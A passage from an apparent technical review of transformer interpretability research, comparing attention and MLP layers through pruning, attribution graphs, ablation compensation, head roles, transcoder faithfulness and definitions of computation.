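This seems to contradict the results for Mistral because the two comparisons measure the size of the intervention differently. An MLP layer in Qwen3-14B has about four times as many parameters as an attention layer. Based on the model's dimensions, 1.5 billion parameters is roughly 24 of its 40 attention layers but only five or six of its MLP layers. Attention therefore looks more dispensable than the MLP layers when the comparison uses equal numbers of layers, but less dispensable when it uses equal numbers of parameters.

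How the researchers removed parts of the model mattered as much as which parts they removed. The model solved no AIME problems after they removed a few whole MLP layers, but it kept most of its ability when they removed a similar amount by cutting the least important neurons from many MLP layers. By their measure, 38% of the neurons accounted for 89% of the total importance. Keeping all the MLP layers therefore seems to matter more to a trained model than keeping them at full width.

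*Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed individual weights, rather than layers or neurons, from reasoning models and found no consistent difference between pruning attention weights and pruning MLP weights. In one 7-billion-parameter model, pruning MLP weights usually did less harm than pruning attention weights when 10% of the weights were removed, but more harm at 20%. In Qwen3-8B, the choice made little difference.

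None of the views predicts this directly, since each describes what a whole layer does, and light pruning can leave that function intact. Removing a whole layer eliminates its function but also changes the input to every later layer. Some of those layers may fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and others may compensate for the missing layer. A fairer test would remove a share of the attention layers from one copy of the model and the same share of the MLP layers from another, then briefly retrain both. If the two copies recovered equally well, the difference in Mistral would be due more to its later layers' reliance on familiar inputs than to anything only an MLP layer can do.

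## What the methods of circuit analysis can and cannot show

Some of the disagreement about attention and MLP layers comes from the methods used to study them. Several explain one kind of layer better than the other, and ablation can make a component look less important than it is.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build these graphs for Anthropic's models, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. It kept the attention layers, but recorded the attention patterns and normalisation factors on the prompt and treated them as constants.

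With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of earlier features' strengths, each multiplied by a weight. That weight is the total over all routes from the earlier feature to the later one through OV circuits and residual connections. The only nonlinear steps left are in the features that replace the MLP layers. An attribution graph of this kind is therefore not evidence that heads only move information, because it would show them as fixed connections whatever they did.

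In the "Nobel Peace" example, the graph would give the neuron an input of 0.8 from "Nobel", 2 from "Peace" and −2 from the constant. If we removed the "Peace" feature, the graph would still predict 0.8 from "Nobel", because it has no edge for the influence of "Peace" on the head. In the actual model, the head would attend less to "Nobel" and supply only 0.33.

The same thing happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the "Aunt Sally" text, which ends with a second "Aunt". The graph connects the "Sally" features directly to the output "Sally" but doesn't show why heads attend to "Sally", which is the main thing to explain about induction. Ameisen and colleagues note that older methods could already explain this in two-layer models. They mostly chose case studies in which attention patterns were not central, so their published examples probably make MLP layers look more important than a random sample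 of prompts would. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is a newer example of this practice.

### Tracing influence through individual heads

QK attribution explains why a head attends where it does, but adding this to a graph also requires knowing which heads carried each influence. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart. At each layer in between, the influence can pass through any head or skip the layer, so five layers with 12 heads each allow $13^5$ routes, more than 370,000, even ignoring the positions they pass through.

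Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. They call this "checkpointing", because each edge now spans only one layer and can't pass through a chain of heads. Suppose a source feature at position $j$ has strength $f_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature at position $i$ in the next layer has strength $f_t$ and direction $v_t$. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge, its head loading, is

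$$f_s f_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\,a^{h}_{ij}.$$

The loading is large if the head attends strongly from $i$ to $j$ and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature.

For "Aunt Sally", the loadings picked out a small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt, and QK attribution showed which features those heads' attention scores depend on. An earlier set of heads copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The scores of these earlier heads came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key, which suggests that they do not simply attend to the previous position whatever it contains. However, the analysis left out information about position.

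The drawback of residual-stream features is that they leave the steps through MLP layers nonlinear. They describe what the stream contains, but they don't replace the MLP computation as transcoder features do. Researchers can only measure how an MLP layer responds to small changes on a given prompt. The "Nobel" neuron, for example, responds to a small change in its "Nobel" input after "The Nobel Peace" but not after "The Nobel Committee", where it is inactive. Researchers therefore have to choose between graphs that handle MLP layers well and graphs that explain attention. Splitting up the weights, as Bushnaq and colleagues did at Goodfire, may suit the two kinds of layer more equally because the same method works for both.

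### Compensation after ablation

If other components compensate for an ablation, the model's loss of performance understates the ablated component's contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with the total effect of ablating it. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

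Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensate for the removal of single heads on ordinary text, but by amounts that vary greatly from token to token. They attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the head supplied 0.5 of the answer's logit of 10, and removing it increases the scaling by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

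In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent backup for an ablated component was already working against that component before the ablation, rather than switching on when it failed, as the name "hydra" suggests. They gradually shifted the one or two neurons that contributed most to a model's true-or-false verdicts towards their values for the opposite verdict. Across four models, the effects of 68 out of 81 later neurons and other directions changed roughly linearly with the size of the shift, whereas the effect of a backup that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of those 68, 52 moved in the opposite direction to the shifted neurons.

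Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much such opposition contributes in indirect object identification. Some heads lower the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. When the researchers ablated the ten most important name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing less, and all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51. The 0.51 could include more of the opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe, so it doesn't show that a true backup exists.

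Compensation also makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. After an ablation that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M recovered completely, while the larger Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to find the opposite for induction. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed up to 63.7% of a model's benefit from repeated text, but only 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. But five heads are a small share of that model's 720, and other heads may already have been doing the same job before the ablation. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ablations of equal direct effect.

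A model can also learn to compensate for missing heads. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) removed the more important half of the heads in V-JEPA, a video transformer, and then trained only its MLP layers. This restored part of the lost accuracy, so the MLP layers had learned to make better use of the remaining heads. Even without training, a head's importance depended on the MLP layer after it. Setting that layer's output to zero considerably changed the importance ranking of some heads in the same block.

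A small loss after removing attention therefore gives only a lower limit on what attention was doing. Yan's experiment on sums in Llama 3 8B is less exposed to this problem than most, because Yan removed all the later attention layers together. No later head could take over, although the MLP layers could have. Researchers can reduce the problem by holding other components at their original values. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3–10% of the heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. Freezing isolates what the altered heads contribute, but it no longer shows how the model would react without the freezing.

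### One head on different texts

Researchers often name a head after what it does on one task. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "First" to "Second". On natural text, one of these heads also completed acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation", it could in principle help predict either "Second" or "FLC".

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Head 2 in layer 10 copies digits and also helps predict the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. To confirm this without relying on the autoencoder, the researchers made a dataset for each behaviour and ablated each head in the layer in turn. Ablating head 2 had the largest effect on both behaviours.

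A head's role may even vary within one task. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) repeatedly estimated whether each head helped, hindered or made no difference. Across the tasks, 84% of heads clearly helped or hindered in at least one run, but only a small fraction did so in every run. A head's role seems to depend on which other heads are active.

A circuit found on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence about what its heads do in general. This applies to both sides of the debate. On other text, a name-mover head might make comparisons, and a boundary head might mostly copy. Tools for examining a head on a broad range of text, like the one Luger and colleagues built, are a better basis for general claims about heads.

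### Transcoders that take a different route

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output without working as the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Olah trained transcoders on random inputs mixed with many copies of one input, which had ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. Because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three, the transcoder learned a single feature that recognised the repeated input and produced its entire output, which no feature in the original layer does.

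In a simplified version, a feature that writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to all three outputs gives the right answer for (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.8, the layer outputs (0.8, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Olah largely solved the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly.

Cross-layer transcoders can skip whole steps of a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small hand-built network. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder computed the final answer directly from the inputs and left out the second step. Its training encourages this, since a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little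 added penalty. In a language model, the same error would make a calculation spread over several MLP layers look like a single lookup. One of the points in dispute is whether these layers calculate or look things up.

How often this happens in language models is unknown. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose true features were known. The directions that transcoder features wrote in had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, while the alternative, sparse autoencoders, did worse at 0.465.

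*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching a model's outputs does not rule out computing them in a different way. Matching them is also hard. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For each graph, they added a correction that made the outputs match exactly, but this can't make the mechanism right. A better check is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for later ones.

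### When an operation counts as computing

Even perfect tools would not settle whether attention heads compute, because people use the word "compute" differently. One could say that a component computes whenever it writes a feature that it did not read. A linear map could then compute, so the definition would include an antonym head that turns "small" into "large", but also a copying head that turns "Sally" into "say Sally". Almost every head would compute in this sense, and the division of labour would fail only because the definition is so broad.

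A stricter test is to replace a component with a linear substitute and see whether the model performs a given task as well. For an MLP layer, the substitute would be the best-fitting linear map, and for a head, a fixed attention pattern combined with the head's own OV circuit. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on heads in V-JEPA, replacing each head's attention pattern with its average attention at each distance in space and time. The fixed patterns recovered 75% of the accuracy lost by ablating the quarter of heads with the shortest range in time, but only 27% of the accuracy lost by ablating the most important quarter.

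This test suits the moderate version of the division of labour. The division should hold for sums, because the main heads that fetch the numbers attend to the same positions on every prompt, so a fixed pattern should be enough for them, and the MLP layers do nonlinear work. It fails for induction, because "Sally" can occur at different positions and a fixed pattern can't adjust to that. Any comparison the task depends on counts as computing here, even if it only determines what to copy.

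Someone who considers that decision part of routing could instead say that a component computes if its output contains task-relevant information that no single vector it read contained. Induction heads and name-mover heads would only move information, because what they copy was already at the position they read from. Boundary heads would compute, since neither the newline nor the current position contains the amount of room left on the line. Concordance heads would probably compute as well. Even a weighted average would sometimes compute, because the output of the counting heads contains the number of characters in a line, which no single token contains. To apply this test, one could train linear probes on each vector that a component reads and on its output, then patch the output to check whether later layers use the new information. By this standard, the division holds for much of retrieval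 and arithmetic but has clear exceptions.

Stored facts are difficult for both of the stricter tests. A linear map can hold many associations, so an MLP layer that links Beats Music to Apple might not count as computing under the linear-substitute test, although most accounts treat fact recall as a main function of MLP layers. A probe trained on some companies could also fail on the rest even if the information was there, because knowing who owns one company doesn't help predict who owns another.
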